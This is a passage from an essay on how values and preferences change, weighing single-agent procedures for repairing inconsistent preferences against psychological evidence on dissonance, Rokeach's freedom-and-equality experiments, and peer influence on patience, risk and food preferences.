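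They say that preferences change through social influence, but also because people adapt to what is available, find out what they enjoy, reflect, or deliberately cultivate a taste, for example by practising an art to appreciate it. When they discuss social influence, they distinguish following a norm because it is convenient from caring about what the norm protects, as a feminist cares about equality, and only the second is a value. They aren't criticising repair procedures, but they give good reasons to think that single-agent methods leave something out. They don't claim that most change is social, or estimate how much of what is left out comes from other people.

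An exchange between Richard Ngo and a commenter on *Value systematization* is more relevant to how common social influence is, though they were arguing about something else. The commenter claimed that learning to think about social groups and countries doesn't change how we care about particular friends. Ngo replied that such changes are very common, because people's identities are so closely tied to those of their groups. A child may belong to a religion or a social class without understanding much about it. As she grows up and builds an identity around it, her friendships with people of other religions or classes become less likely to last. Ngo asked how many college students with strong political beliefs would say those beliefs hadn't affected how they felt about friends who disagreed.

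The commenter conceded the point, said that people are messy, and switched to an example about gears in a machine. Ngo brought up groups even though his own theory is about how one agent simplifies its values. But a rhetorical question about students is weak evidence of how often this happens. Some students may also have come to like their friends less because they learned what those friends believed, without changing their own values.

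### Advice instead of prediction

A defender of repair procedures can reply that the procedures are meant to advise agents, and that it is unfair to judge them as predictions. This is largely true of niplav's work. An adviser who finds no cycle in Ruth's preferences may also seem to have nothing to fix.

But people can be consistent and still have reason to doubt their preferences. A woman raised to always put her husband's wishes above her own, for example, would have consistent preferences, so a procedure for repairing inconsistency would leave them unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, and that many social norms shape people's preferences against their own interests. To help this woman, an adviser would need to know how she came to have her preferences.

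The origin of a preference cycle also affects what advice to give. If Ruth's cycle comes from weighing taste, health and price, she should think about which of them matters most. If it comes from copying Ana, Ben and Cass, she should probably try the dishes and make up her own mind. The graph is the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only the graph cannot give the right advice in each.

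### Other people as evidence or environment

Another reply is that a single-agent model can include other people the same way it includes the weather or prices. It could, for example, treat their opinions as evidence. If Ana has eaten at a restaurant and Ruth hasn't, Ana's enthusiasm gives Ruth a reason to expect good food, and Ruth's values needn't change. An AI assistant could likewise aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because it doesn't cover changes that make someone different without making her better informed. If Ruth gradually comes to care about animals because everyone around her does, she may not have learned any fact that her earlier self missed.

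Alternatively, other people's preferences can be an input to Ruth's utility function. Suppose she gets 5 from stew and 4 from fish, while Ana gets 2 from stew and 6 from fish, and Ruth adds half of Ana's utility to her own. When they share a meal, stew is worth 5 + 1 = 6 to Ruth and fish is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so she chooses fish. When she eats alone, she chooses stew. One fixed utility function therefore explains why her choice depends on Ana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such preferences recursive or interdependent. They accept this approach as another partial solution, but object that it doesn't help us judge whether Ana's influence on Ruth is good.

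The model also assumes that Ruth gives Ana's preferences a weight of one half, without explaining how she came to care about Ana or why the weight might grow. It doesn't cover the case in which Ruth keeps choosing fish for years after Ana has moved away. That would be better evidence that her values had changed than anything she does while Ana is at the table.

A model could include a rule by which Ruth's values change in response to Ana's, which would make it a model of social influence. It could treat Ana as part of the environment only as long as Ruth didn't influence her in return. Suppose each of them adopts the other's ranking every week. If they do so at the same moment, they swap rankings forever. If Ruth goes first, she takes Ana's ranking and they agree from then on. So to predict Ruth's ranking, we have to know how and when Ana changes hers.

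niplav suggests a modest step in this direction as future research. One agent would move around its own preference graph, breaking cycles as it found them, while an adversary tried to use it as a money pump. The order in which the adversary made its offers could then affect which of Ruth's preferences gave way, so the model might settle some of the ties that the graph leaves open. But it would cover only one kind of influence. Ruth would learn from being exploited, and she wouldn't come to share any of the adversary's values.

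### One agent as a committee

The most interesting reply is that one agent can be modelled as a group of subagents, parts of the agent that each have their own preferences in the model. niplav mentions that HodgeRank, originally a method for combining many people's ratings, could be used to model an agent this way, but doesn't pursue the idea.

In one of niplav's examples, three voters each rate only two of the three options a, b and c. The first rates a at 4 and b at 3, the second rates b at 4 and c at 3, and the third rates c at 4 and a at 3. HodgeRank assigns every option a utility of zero, just as it does for one person with a cycle of equally strong preferences. The mathematics is the same for a single divided person and for several people who disagree.

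But voters may misreport their preferences to serve their own interests. If the first voter instead assigns 5 to a, 3 to b and 1 to c, the utilities become 1, 0 and −1, which is the order that voter wanted. So if we think of Ruth as a committee, we must ask whether her subagents would be honest with one another. That question doesn't arise if the arrows in her graph are only data about her preferences.

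Subagents can also represent incomplete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses the idea that an agent that has incomplete preferences but can't be exploited is equivalent to a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. Suppose one part of Ruth prefers stew to fish, another prefers fish to stew, and she changes dishes only when both parts agree. She will go on eating whichever dish her parents always served. The model therefore shows how upbringing could have a lasting effect on someone who is never inconsistent, but it doesn't explain why Ruth's parents served what they did.

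A committee with vetoes also misses out on free money. Suppose Ruth has stew, and someone offers her £1 to swap it for fish and then another £1 to swap back. The part of her that prefers stew vetoes the first swap, so she ends up with stew and no money, when she could have had stew and £2. Her two parts would do better to agree in advance to accept both offers. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the objection that subagents will therefore make contracts with one another until the whole agent has complete preferences and maximises a single utility function. The committee would then turn into an agent with fixed values.

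It isn't obvious that people should always want to reach that stage. Parents who would have been just as happy with a different child don't usually regret being unwilling to exchange the one they have. Ngo describes another drawback in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. Suppose two agents both want the same cake, value every slice equally, and merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Unless the weights are equal, the merged agent gives the whole cake to the one with the larger weight, and nothing separately protects the other's interests. The two might think it fairer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two.

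*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes preferences as subagents that compete for an agent's attention. For example, suppose Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. These preferences rarely compete, because one matters when he shops and the other when he visits home. Then his family cook him chicken for Christmas dinner. If he eats it, he may feel guilty and give money to an animal charity. If he refuses, he may make up for it by being especially grateful for everything else. He may also decide that his family matter less to him because they aren't vegans, in which case his wish to be a good family member has lost some of its power.

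This is a plausible account of what goes on in Bob, but his family started the process by cooking the chicken. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about someone with a hangover. Her wish to be productive ought to win eventually, because it gives her a reason to prevent future drinking, while her wish to have fun tonight gives her no reason to defend future parties. Yet many people keep partying for years, and the commenter thinks this is partly because social cues and advertising keep reinforcing their wish to party.

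The committee model also has to explain where its members come from. If the membership is fixed, all value change is a shift of power between values the agent already had. Ruth's concern for animals must then have been in her from the beginning, an assumption Ammann finds implausible for a finite mind. If new members can join, other people are an obvious source of them, and the model has to explain how those people introduce them. Ngo thinks that an idea about rationality that doesn't make sense for groups probably doesn't make sense for individuals either. On that view, the subagent reply gives us more reason to study how agents affect one another.

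The objection about consistent preferences therefore counts against repair as a prediction, but it counts against repair as advice only when there is reason to distrust how the preferences arose. The objection about ties counts against both uses. None of the three replies resolves the model's lack of an input for other people or its fixed list of options, because each reply either leaves the gap open or adds something about other agents that the original model didn't contain. How much value change the models miss depends on how often people change their values because they have noticed a contradiction.

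## Whether noticing an inconsistency changes people's values

Psychologists have studied how people respond to their own inconsistencies since the 1950s. They usually study people whose values clash with their self-image, or who have just argued for something they oppose, and rarely people with preference cycles like Ruth's. A repair procedure would change nothing for many of the people in these studies, because their preferences are already consistent. For example, a student can consistently rank freedom first and equality eleventh, but the best-known experiments on value change got students to revise such rankings by suggesting that the students were selfish.

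### Rokeach's experiments on freedom and equality

The psychologist Milton Rokeach began experiments on this question at Michigan State University in 1966. He thought that people have inconsistencies in their values without realizing it, and that someone who notices one will feel dissatisfied with themselves and change. McLellan, who worked closely with Rokeach, describes the main experiment in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (1974).

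Students first ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and family security, and guessed how students at their university ranked them on average. The experimenter then showed them the real averages from 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

Next, the students said how they felt about the civil rights movement and saw a second table. In it, students on all sides ranked freedom very highly, but opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while activists ranked it even higher than freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might want freedom for themselves and be indifferent to other people's. The students then compared their own rankings with both tables. A control group only ranked the values.

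Rokeach tested the students again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after 15 to 17 months. Those who had been through the session generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. Up to 21 months after the session, they were more likely to do things like join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. This makes it unlikely that they were only telling the experimenter what he wanted to hear.

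### Inconsistency or other people's opinions?

Besides discovering an inconsistency, the students had learned what their peers valued and heard an authority imply that some of those peers were selfish. McLellan ran an experiment to try to separate these influences. He randomly assigned 300 students to five groups, and they ranked the values three weeks before the session and four weeks after it. The table gives the average final ranks, adjusted for initial differences, where 1 is the most important and 18 the least.

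| What the session included | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Everything except ranking one's own values | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Everything except the experimenter's interpretation | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Everything except other students' rankings | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Control | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Compared with the control group, the full session raised equality by almost two places and freedom by almost one. Students who hadn't ranked their own values during the session raised freedom by 1.4 places, but the 0.8-place rise in their ranking of equality may have been due to chance. Neither value rose significantly when McLellan left out the experimenter's interpretation or the other students' rankings.

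McLellan explains this without assuming that the students were following their peers, although it looks like evidence that they were. People find it hard to rank abstract words like "equality" and have little confidence in their rankings. When they see that other students' rankings match what they already know about those students, they accept that the exercise measures something real and can no longer dismiss their own rankings as meaningless.

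The students can't have raised equality in their rankings simply by copying the average student, who ranked it only eleventh. The control group also saw the average rankings, but nobody commented on them. The students might have copied the civil rights activists instead, but in an earlier experiment one group still raised equality, though somewhat less, when Rokeach left out the table about civil rights.

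The experimenter's interpretation seems to have mattered because few students reached it on their own. Of the 62 students who had to interpret the tables themselves, 41 missed the contrast between wanting freedom for oneself and wanting it for everyone. Among those who had ranked both values low, only one saw it. These students were like Ruth before her friend asked why she dotes on her dog and eats pigs, in that the inconsistency was already there but it took another person to make it matter.

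It is less clear which inconsistency the students were resolving. If it was the gap between their rankings of freedom and equality, that gap should have narrowed. It was 3.7 places in the control group and 2.7 after the full session, but 4.3 among the students who didn't rank their own values, because freedom rose more than equality. Rokeach's theory allows for this, because the conflict he had in mind was between a value and a person's self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as democratic has a reason to rank both values higher.

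Brown tested the same method with different values. When he replaced freedom with happiness, students still ranked equality higher over the following six weeks. When he also replaced civil rights with another topic, nothing changed. He concluded that the argument about civil rights had worked by making students feel selfish. If so, the method depends on an implied accusation of selfishness, and we shouldn't expect every inconsistency to have the same effect.

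Evidence about the role of peers also conflicts. McLellan warns that his groups differed in several ways at once, so he can't be sure which difference mattered. A later doctoral study compared self-dissatisfaction with the influence of a reference group and found almost the opposite. Students raised their ranking of equality significantly more than the control group only when the experimenter suggested an inconsistency without using outside information. Seeing a group's rankings had no such effect, and neither did a close copy of Rokeach's original session. That the copy failed is a reason to be less confident in the method, even though several earlier experiments had found an effect.

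### Children whose values don't fit together

Rokeach's experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to participants. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether inconsistency also precedes change when no experimenter intervenes. The study combined 13 samples, totalling 7,126 children and adolescents from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, who reported their values two to six times at intervals of three months to two years. Daniel and colleagues chose young people because adults' values rarely change, so the results may not apply to someone of Ruth's age.

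The study uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to favour the same actions, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. A child's values are coherent if she gives neighbouring values similar importance and opposite values different importance. A girl who cares equally about doing things her own way and doing as she is told has incoherent values in this sense. Her preferences can still be consistent, because a utility function can give two things the same weight.

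Daniel and colleagues placed the values and the children on a map, with each child closest to the values she considered most important. They measured a child's incoherence by how badly the map fitted her answers. They made two maps for each sample: the normative structure, with the values positioned using the children's own answers, and the theoretical structure, with the values fixed in Schwartz's circle.

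Children whose values were less coherent went on to change them more. The pooled correlations between incoherence and change were 0.29 to 0.40 for the normative structure and 0.15 to 0.20 for the theoretical one. Squaring these shows that incoherence can account for 8 to 16 per cent of the differences in change for the normative structure and 2 to 4 per cent for the theoretical one. Age made little difference.

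Part of this association could come from careless answers. If a child ticks boxes at random, her first answers will fit the map badly and her second answers will differ from her first. She will look both incoherent and changeable even if her values stay the same. Careless answers should affect trends over three or more rounds less. The normative correlation for those trends was 0.29, compared with as much as 0.40 for the difference between the first two rounds. Careless answers could explain some of that drop, but the trends also came from fewer samples.

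Two things could explain why the normative structure predicted change better. The first is social influence. Daniel and colleagues suggest that children take on values from their groups, and that a group with coherent values may draw its members towards the same structure. Schools that grade children partly on obedience, for instance, may teach them that achievement and conformity go together. A child who keeps the two separate would fit Schwartz's circle but differ from her classmates.

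The other reason is that the normative map may be a better measure, because it allows for what the values mean to children of that age and culture. A child can also fit the map without sharing her peers' priorities, because it shows which values go together, not which come first. A girl who cares most about security can fit it perfectly even if everyone around her cares most about excitement. To test the social explanation, researchers would have to check whether incoherent children later move towards their own group's structure.

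Incoherence could also result from a change that has already begun. Suppose a new friend leads a boy to care more about independence, and he comes to care less about conformity only later. A survey taken between the two changes would show that his values were incoherent, and the next survey would show that he cared less about conformity. His incoherence would then predict the second change, even though his friend had started the process.

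### Looking for reasons

People can also change their values by thinking about them, even without finding a contradiction. Maio and Olson proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments for them. In their first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed those values. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters hadn't given them reasons supporting the values. In the third, the effect appeared in people with a range of personalities.

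This is some evidence against the causal part of the claim, because people changed their values by thinking after the experimenters asked them for reasons. But it gives little support to repair procedures, because these people had too few reasons for their values, which isn't the same as having inconsistent preferences. The second experiment also suggests that other people can keep a value stable by supplying arguments for it.

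Some of these changes may not have been real. Among people who adapt their behaviour a great deal to the company they are in, the new ratings predicted related attitudes less well than the old ones had. If Ruth rates equality lower after struggling to defend it, but her political opinions fit her old rating better, she may just be confused about her values.

### Cognitive dissonance after the replications

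According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find having inconsistent thoughts unpleasant and look for ways to relieve the discomfort. One way is to change an attitude, which is narrower than a value because it concerns one particular thing, such as tuition fees.

In the standard test, a student writes in favour of a policy she opposes. If the experimenter tells her to do it, she can blame him for the inconsistency. If he stresses that she is free to refuse, she can't blame him, so she should be more likely to decide the policy isn't so bad. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper found that free choice had a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten students in each group.

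Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy rose by 1.00 among students who wrote in favour of it but were free to refuse, by 0.97 among those instructed to write in favour of it, and by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. The first group did feel freer than the second, but this made no difference to their attitudes. Immediately after the task, the first group was 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to the policy than the students who wrote about something else.

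Arguing for something one opposes still has a small effect on attitudes, and inconsistency may be the cause. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about a neutral topic. But among students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt worst while writing were the least favourable to it afterwards, so there is no sign that discomfort drove the change. As Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge, the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. The test is also weak evidence about values, because it measured a single attitude straight after the task.

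In another common test of dissonance, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose Ruth's true liking for two posters is 7 and 5, but she rates imprecisely and gives both a 6. She picks the one she really prefers, then rates them more accurately as 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, although her preferences haven't changed. *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm*, a methodological review, reproduced this pattern in simulations and noted that researchers were still publishing studies that didn't address the problem.

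Since then, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias could explain it. Choosing something therefore seems to make people like it more. But these are preferences between particular items, and a person can come to prefer one poster to another without changing her values.

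This effect might still help a repair procedure break ties. Ruth's cycle among stew, fish and lentils has three equally close repairs. If she happens to choose stew one day, she may come to like it a little more, choose it again, and eventually settle on the ranking that puts stew first. This could happen without anyone else influencing her, although her first choice might depend on what the canteen had left.

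### The amount of change and its direction

When Ruth notices that she dotes on her dog but eats pigs, she could remove the conflict by giving up pork or by deciding that she has been too sentimental about the dog. We can infer from her discomfort that she is likely to change something, but not which change she will make.

McLellan asked three of the groups in his experiment whether they were satisfied with their ranking of equality, and between a quarter and a third of each group weren't. After the full session, which included both the other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation, dissatisfied students moved equality up or down by an average of 4.3 places, and satisfied students by 1.6. Without the other students' rankings, the averages were 2.6 and 1.6. In all three groups, dissatisfaction predicted how far students would move equality, but equality rose on average only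 after the full session.

Daniel and colleagues measured how much each child's values changed but didn't examine which values became more important, so their study doesn't show the direction of change either.

Rokeach did predict the direction of change: he thought people change whatever conflicts with their self-image. Later versions of dissonance theory moved the same way. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) observe in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* that the motive in these versions looks more like protecting self-esteem than keeping one's thoughts logically consistent. Protecting self-esteem is a different principle from making the fewest changes that restore consistency. If Ruth thinks of herself as kind, she may give up a dozen meat dishes rather than make the single change of admitting that she doesn't care about animals.

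A study by Waddell, which McLellan describes, shows how hard this theory is to test. Waddell tried to make black students at a southern American university more militant by telling them that students committed to helping black people ranked "a world at peace" sixteenth. Their values differed from the control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suggests that the students didn't see themselves as opposed to peace, so they had no conflict to resolve. He may be right, but he came up with this explanation after the result was known. He admits that researchers in this tradition, himself included, had assumed what students' self-images were without measuring them.

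If self-image does determine the direction, its source matters too. Rokeach thought that society is the main influence on how people see their own competence and morality. On his account, people resolve their own inconsistencies by a standard they learned from others.

Inconsistency probably causes people's values to change, but the effects in these studies are modest, and an inconsistency is a poor predictor of which way they will change. The strongest evidence is that one session moved equality by about two places in a ranking of 18 values, and that in some experiments the change lasted over a year. But most students needed someone to point out the conflict, and none of these experiments tested whether people resolve a conflict by making the fewest changes possible.

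## How other people change a person's values, and by how much

People can influence one another's values without pointing out any contradiction, and values can also change without anyone else's influence. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin list five ways values change: priming, adaptation, identification, consistency maintenance and direct persuasion.

### Five routes to value change

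Priming means that something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind. In one experiment, Chinese people fluent in English filled in a questionnaire about their values, and those who answered in English gave individualistic values more priority than those who answered in Chinese. Adaptation means that people in new circumstances come to care less about values they can't act on and more about values their circumstances reward. A study of American workers found that those whose jobs required independent work had become more self-directed ten years later.

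Identification means adopting the values of a group one has come to feel part of. Consistency maintenance covers Rokeach's experiments on freedom and equality, as well as cases where people infer their values from their own behaviour. Direct persuasion includes sermons, advertising campaigns and staff training.

| Route | How it might affect Ruth | Does it need another agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | She passes a field of calves on her way to work | No, but people produce many of the reminders |
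| Adaptation | She takes a job at an animal shelter | No, but new circumstances usually include new people |
| Identification | She comes to see herself as one of a group of vegetarian friends | Yes |
| Consistency maintenance | She compares her dog with the pigs she eats | No, but someone else may point out the conflict |
| Direct persuasion | A campaigner argues with her in the street | Yes |

Only identification and direct persuasion need another agent, and Bardi and Goodwin believe that direct persuasion causes little value change. People tend to resist when they notice someone trying to change their attitudes, and they should resist more when the target is a value, because values are more central to how they see themselves. Bardi and Goodwin expect persuasion to work mainly on weakly held values, or by strengthening values people already hold. They infer this from research on attitudes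 rather than from measurements of value change. If they are right, the causal part of the claim depends largely on identification, and on how much of the other three routes is social.

People can also adapt their values in response to what other agents do, without adopting those agents' values. People in the United States valued security more after the Oklahoma City bombing, as did people in Finland after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and people in Britain after the London bombings of 2005. Security is an exception to the rule that people care less about what they can't have. Bardi and Goodwin explain that security meets a basic need, so people value it more when they feel unsafe.

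They expect most changes to be temporary, whichever route produces them. People rarely think about their values, and they tend to notice and remember events that fit the values they already have, so a single reminder or argument wears off unless it prompts a lot of thought. Lasting change usually takes repeated influence in the same direction, as when a migrant hears a new language every day.

### Other people's choices as evidence about oneself

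In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) offer a way to calculate how much Ruth should change her values when she learns what a friend values. They propose that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's choices as evidence about those tastes. A taste here is the weight someone gives to one feature of the options, such as the delay before a payment or, in Ruth's case, the suffering involved in producing a meal.

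Suppose Ruth's best estimate of the weight she gives to animal suffering is 0.30, with a variance of 4 measuring her uncertainty. Her friend Ana seems to give it a weight of 0.60, which has a variance of 8 as evidence about Ruth's own taste. Suppose 2 of the 8 comes from Ruth's uncertainty about what Ana really wants, and the other 6 from her doubt about whether Ana's tastes are any guide to her own. The model treats both women as members of one group whose tastes vary around an unknown average. If the variance within the group is 3, it contributes 6 because Ruth and Ana may each differ from the average.

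Ruth combines the two estimates by dividing each by its variance, so that the more certain one counts for more:

(0.30/4 + 0.60/8) ÷ (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.15 ÷ 0.375 = 0.40.

She moves a third of the way towards Ana. She would have moved only to 0.33 if she had been surer of herself, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, or if Ana had seemed so unlike her that the second variance was 36. The update lowers her own variance from 4 to about 2.7, so the next friend will move her less than Ana did.

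It is debatable whether this is value change. In the model, Ruth has a true taste that she is trying to discover, much as Hanson considered treating surface values as estimates of deep ones. On that reading, she has only changed a belief about herself. But Moutoussis and colleagues hold that her uncertain estimate guides her choices, so once it changes she will choose differently even when she eats alone. If the new estimate lasts, that seems enough to count as a change in her values.

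The account models only one agent's mind, but it differs from a procedure for repairing inconsistent preferences because Ruth's values change when she is unsure, even if her preferences are consistent.

### Experiments on patience

Moutoussis and colleagues tested the idea on patience, which economists measure by how quickly a reward loses value as its delay grows. In their formula, a reward R after a delay D is worth R/(1 + KD) now, where a higher K means less patience. If K is 0.01 per day, £30 in 100 days is worth £15 now, and if K is 0.1 per day, it is worth £2.73.

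The 738 participants, aged 14 to 24, first made 60 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They then learned to predict the choices of a simulated partner whose discount rate, K, was about ten times higher or lower than their own, and afterwards chose for themselves again. The researchers told them that there were no right answers and that they would receive the money from one of their own choices, so anyone who copied the partner against their own wishes risked getting a reward they liked less. The vast majority still shifted towards the partner's K, and few went past it.

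People who were less sure of their own tastes moved further, as did people who treated the partner's tastes as more relevant. These correlations fit the theory but support it less than they appear to, because the researchers estimated both quantities from data that included the choices people made after meeting the partner. They also had little independent evidence of how relevant anyone thought the partner was. The model didn't predict a slight drift towards patience, which may have occurred because people are embarrassed to seem impatient.

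The earlier paper *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2015) reports the same shift in a group of 27 people. The shift also appeared when the experimenters told people that the partner was a computer, which a wish to fit in can hardly explain. In another version, people saw the same options as dots on a graph and learned to sort them by position, without having to think about anyone's preferences. Their patience didn't change, so the shift doesn't seem to come merely from pressing the same buttons as the partner. Something about working out what another agent wants seems to matter, although these groups were small.

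Face-to-face contact has a similar effect. Bixter and Luhmann (2021), in *The social contagion of temporal discounting in small social networks*, put 117 students into chains of three. The first and second students agreed on a series of choices between less money sooner and more money later, then the second did the same with the third, who never met the first. When the first student later chose alone, the second student's initial impatience predicted the first's choices nearly as well as the first's own initial impatience (coefficients of 0.42 for the second student's and 0.55 for the first's).

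The first student's impatience also had some effect on the third's. The coefficient for that indirect path was 0.07 in the full statistical model and 0.19 in a simpler one, so influence weakened considerably with each step. The money was hypothetical, the session took less than an hour, and there was no comparison group without partners. People may also have been repeating compromises they had just agreed to.

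People become less susceptible to influence as they grow up. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, gave the patience task to nearly 800 people aged 14 to 24 and retested many of them about a year and a half later. Older participants moved less towards the partner than younger ones, and individuals moved less at the second test than at the first. In the paper's model, this happens because people become more certain about what they want. But age explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in how far people moved, so a 24-year-old is not much harder to influence in this task than a 15-year-old.

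Among participants under 18, those who were more easily influenced later reported larger improvements in their friendships. Susceptibility to peers may help young people make friends, although psychologists often treat it as a weakness. The researchers found no link between susceptibility and later drinking, smoking or cannabis use.

In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 121 people, most of them middle-aged or older and some with brain damage. The preferences of people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, shifted further towards those of an impulsive partner than healthy people's did. They were no less sure of their own preferences, so uncertainty can't be the only thing that determines how easily someone is influenced.

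### Caution spreads more easily than daring

The Bayesian account allows some people to have more influence than others, but it doesn't predict which people. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, found a consistent difference in studying risk instead of patience. Forty people chose between sure sums and gambles, and at intervals watched a cautious person and a daring one choose.

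The researchers described each person's attitude to risk by a number α, so that a chance p of winning r is worth p × r^α. At an α of 1, a 50 per cent chance of winning 40 is worth as much as a sure 20. The same gamble was worth 80 per cent as much as the sure sum to the cautious person, whose α was 0.68, and 83 per cent more than the sure sum to the daring one, whose α was 1.87.

On average, participants moved towards both the cautious and the daring person, but they moved further towards the cautious one relative to the distance they could have moved. Participants who started one unit further from the cautious person moved about 0.45 units more, while distance from the daring person made no clear difference. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered replication with 61 new participants. This time they used the recorded choices of real people, and they checked that participants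 weren't confusing their own choices with their predictions of someone else's.

When the odds were unknown rather than uncertain, participants again moved towards the people they watched, but there was no reliable difference between the shift towards caution and the shift towards risk. So the asymmetry is not general, but it does mean that two people who influence each other won't necessarily settle halfway between their starting positions.

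### How long the shift lasts

The experiments on patience and risk measured people's preferences during the session or straight after it. Reiter and colleagues brought participants back to see how far their preferences would shift in a new session, not to check whether they had kept the patience they picked up from the earlier partner.

Findings on lasting effects depend on what researchers measured. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), participants rated faces for attractiveness, saw a peer group's ratings, and then rated the faces again. They still leaned towards the group's opinion up to three days later, but not after a week. *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* also reports an effect after three days. People who had seen peers favour healthy food rated unhealthy food at 3.95 on average, compared with 4.60 for people who had seen no peer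 ratings. The effect extended to foods whose peer ratings they had never seen, which suggests that they had learned something more general than their peers' opinions of particular foods.

The longest-lasting effect comes from an experiment on perception. In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, 90 minutes of training with a partner shifted the point at which people switched from one visual judgement to another, and the shift was still there up to six weeks later. But how someone sees an image, or how attractive they find a stranger, is very different from what they value.

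Ordinary life differs from these experiments in ways that could make other people's influence stronger or weaker. Ruth eats with her friends every week, and Bardi and Goodwin think lasting change requires repetition. But she doesn't spend dinner predicting Ana's choices one after another and finding out each time whether she was right. The experiments show that other people can shift preferences, but not that these shifts build up into new values.

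### Do people change to fit a setting, or choose one that fits?

Police officers care more about conformity than most people, and business students care more about power than psychology students. One explanation is socialisation, where the people around them change their values, and another is that people choose work and courses that suit the values they already have. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* by measuring people's values soon after they entered a new setting and again months or years later.

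The first group was 39 police trainees in England. In the second week of training, before they had worked with experienced officers, they already valued conformity and power more than other British people their age, and self-direction less. Over the next nine months they made arrests, worked in places such as prisons, and learned from senior colleagues, but their values did not move any further in the expected direction. If anything, they differed slightly less from the general population than at the start.

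The second group consisted of 131 psychology students and 65 business students, followed from the start of their first year to the start of their third. At the start, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. Neither group moved towards the values of its future profession. To check whether students had adapted within their first few weeks, Bardi and colleagues also questioned 107 people who were fairly or completely sure of their choice of subject but wouldn't start for another 8 to 11 months. These people already showed the same differences.

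There was one hint of influence among the students. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to care more about power. But this change may have come first and led them to consider management.

The third group was 151 Poles who had just moved to Britain. Young adults in Britain valued self-direction, stimulation, pleasure and kindness to those close to them more than young adults in Poland did. They valued tradition, conformity, security and power less. Within three months of arriving, the migrants already differed from people in Poland in the direction of the British on six of these eight values. Over the next eighteen months, the measured difference between the migrants' overall value profile and the British one roughly halved.

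Bardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly choose settings that fit their values, and that socialisation becomes visible only when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who values independence can pursue it at weekends, but a migrant's job, acquaintances, language and institutions are all new, which leaves fewer places to live by the old values.

The evidence for socialisation among the migrants is less clear for individual values. Only self-direction and power changed significantly when considered separately. Self-direction rose from 0.41, close to the British average of 0.48, to 0.66, so the migrants were further from that average after eighteen months than when they arrived. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants may have been trying too hard to fit in, or that living in Britain gave them more chances to act independently. The second explanation is adaptation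 and needn't involve anyone else's values.

The change in power is even harder to interpret. The migrants' average rose from −1.39 to −1.08, having started below the averages for both Britain (−0.93) and Poland (−0.67), so it moved closer to both by the same amount. The migrants may have cared unusually little about power around the time of the move and then begun to return to normal.

The evidence for selection has weaknesses too, because nobody measured the police recruits or the migrants before they made their choice. The recruits filled in the questionnaire in a police classroom, after taking an oath and being fitted for uniforms. Some may therefore have answered as future police officers, since people answer questions about values somewhat differently depending on the role they have in mind. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, asked about 2,000 adolescents in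 Israel and Germany how much they valued the same things as a family member, as a student and as a citizen. The correlations between roles were only 0.21 to 0.60.

A group of 39 is also too small to reveal a modest change, and averages hide changes in opposite directions. The recruits' average rating of security didn't change significantly, but their individual ratings at the start hardly predicted their ratings nine months later (a correlation of 0.12). Perhaps the job made some of them care more about security and others less.

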